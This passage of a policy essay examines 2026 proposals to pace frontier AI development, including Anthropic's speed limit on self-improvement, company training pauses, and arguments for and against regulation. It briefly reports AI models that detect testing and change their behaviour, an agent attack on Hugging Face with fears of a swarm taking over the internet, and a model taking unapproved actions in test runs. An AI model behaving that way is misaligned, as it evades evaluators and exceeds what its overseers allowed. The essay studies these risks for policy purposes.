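The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices by early 2025, and its reviewers can still assess how well most of them perform. COMPAS, the best-known sentencing tool, predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers do. Its method is a trade secret, so a court could solve much of the problem by ordering its developer to disclose it. Disclosure helps less with a frontier model that can detect when it is being tested and change its behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to the model's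 parameters and training records doesn't solve this.

Rost alone rated all six arrangements and offers the results as hypotheses. The most capable systems in the comparison also have some of the weakest institutions, so it is hard to tell which explains the poor oversight. If weak institutions are the cause, governments could improve oversight by spending more to strengthen them. But if the systems are too capable for people to assess, more staff will help much less, and the case for slowing development is stronger.

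### From an open letter to a speed limit

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Quartz. The call came in a post by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute. The condition, according to Fortune (2026), is that several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms.

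On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include several senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They didn't ask anyone to stop or pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

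In a 4 September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their recently written laws are among the strongest AI laws in the country.

Eight days later, Amodei (2026) made his own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gives two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Once evaluators are embedded, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits,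 and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would bar a company from using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will start with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

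If every generation has to wait *w* days before helping to build the next, the number of generations that can build on each other in a year is at most

N = 365 / w

A 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. The Indian Express lists three internal Anthropic models for July to October, a pace of roughly nine or ten a year. So Anthropic's 14-day rule would barely constrain its current pace, while the proposed law could slow it considerably. Even the longer wait wouldn't limit how much each generation improves, and older models could continue to help during the wait.

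### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have also paused some of their own work. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. The table adds details about OpenAI's pauses from Axios, AP and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and about Anthropic's pauses from The Straits Times and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data.

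| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run using reinforcement learning (trial and reward) | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September; no end date announced at the time |
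| Anthropic | Training in its riskier simulated environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably is substantial for a company in that position, but it is only about a third of the time horizon's doubling time, and less than half the 113 days that METR's review of Anthropic's July models took to appear.

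Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. It denies that an incident caused the delay. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suspects that the company missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, though Anthropic had disclosed the postponement in its October share prospectus, where misleading investors would be legally risky.

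Anthropic also continued to release models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more on 9 November, before it paused general releases. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC.

### Would a slowdown hold?

Axios describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but each could gain customers by continuing while the others waited, and would lose out by waiting alone. A company's leaders can publicly support slowing down while it keeps releasing models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call in September. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

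Elon Musk also endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would give outsiders more time to prepare for a launch, but it wouldn't have prevented break-ins during testing.

Verification may be harder still. In June Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The comparison has the same weakness as the one with nuclear inspection, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers. A waiting period is easier to check, because it has a start date and the company can log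 what each model does. Anthropic's rule would still leave loopholes, since it exempts safety work and covers only models that advance the frontier, and somebody has to decide which work and models qualify.

A pause triggered by a dangerous test result would be easier to justify than a general slowdown. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal to tie pauses to evaluations, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But such a pause depends on reliable tests, which evaluators are struggling to produce.

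Even if developers kept to a pause, it would help public institutions only if they used the time. A government would need money and posts ready when the pause began, since recruitment alone could take longer than six weeks.

Other critics want to go further than a slowdown. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A ban would avoid arguments about the right speed, but like a slowdown it would face the problems of rivals and verification, and lawmakers would have to define "too powerful".

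### The case for light oversight

President Trump rejected Amodei's September call with the words "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed with it. A serious argument for their side is that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who are close behind. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei himself thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days even once, it would use up a quarter to half of that lead. Users might then switch to Chinese models that no American evaluator had tested before release.

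Premature rules also have drawbacks. Even a sensible measure can quickly become outdated, as the EU's computing threshold shows. Rules can also favour large companies, which have more lawyers and can bear the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's plan would let established developers write the rules and keep others out, and that it does nothing to restrain the officials who could block models. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a slowdown would also mean that patients die who might otherwise have been saved.

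A sudden halt to AI development carries a large economic risk. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares, so a halt could hurt many people who have never used a chatbot.

Companies also know their own systems better than any official can. McCandlish concedes that outsiders struggle to judge the speed of progress because most research happens inside the companies. Developers can change a safeguard within days, and their engineers learn to defend against misuse by working with capable models. Improve the News presents a version of this argument, that a pause would make AI more dangerous by depriving defenders of practical experience.

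The Trump administration has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In an executive order of 2 June, the administration told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework (EM360Tech, 2026). The White House accord in September was also voluntary. This approach lets the government learn about models without writing detailed rules for a technology that may soon change.

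### How the other side replies

On China, Amodei would combine a slowdown with restrictions on exports of advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. That would help preserve the American lead, but it could make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the September essay as a "Cold War playbook". Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they are far from agreeing on a common pace of development. Spending on security would arguably serve both goals better, since a country can't keep its lead if rivals can steal its best models.

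Oversight has sometimes been heavy even without legislation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. A published rule with an appeals process could well burden a company less than a sudden order like this.

Opponents of regulation have also tried to stop states from acting. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei objected because there was no federal policy to replace the state rules, and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general also opposed the ban. Amodei still wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

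A more basic weakness of the argument from expertise is that a company can understand a danger and still have commercial reasons not to act on it. OpenAI, for example, had warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic campaigns for caution, but its record is also mixed. According to Freedom Bunker, its Mythos 5 model took 17 of the 19 unapproved actions that the British institute found in 122 test runs.

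Mandatory paperwork wouldn't necessarily fix this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law alongside its separate policy, and suspects that a determined company could game any required risk report without much difficulty. This supports independent inspection, but also the claim that badly designed rules mostly produce documents.

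Some opponents of new rules would rely on lawsuits instead. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but doesn't think liability is enough. Courts usually act after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Lawsuits work better for ordinary harms, where victims can show what happened and the developer can afford to compensate them.

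### Facts that could change minds

The two camps disagree partly about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress, and partly about facts that researchers could check.

The speed of automated research is probably the most important uncertainty. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and similar access to OpenAI and Google would show whether Anthropic is unusual. If AI's contribution to research levelled off at all three companies, institutions would have more time and the case for a speed limit would weaken. If the companies kept accelerating without using much more computing power, it would be hard to argue that ordinary hiring and lawmaking could keep up.

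Anthropic's promised 14-day wait offers an easy way to test whether such promises can be verified. METR's team inside the company could compare the date a model finished training with the records of what it then worked on, and publish whether Anthropic kept its promise. If evaluators inside the company can't determine whether it did, there is little hope of checking a similar promise by a developer in China.

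Some evidence about self-policing will come in January. Anthropic says it will extend its pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. That promise would be much easier to judge if Anthropic published, before deciding, what would count as enough progress and let METR say whether it had met that standard.
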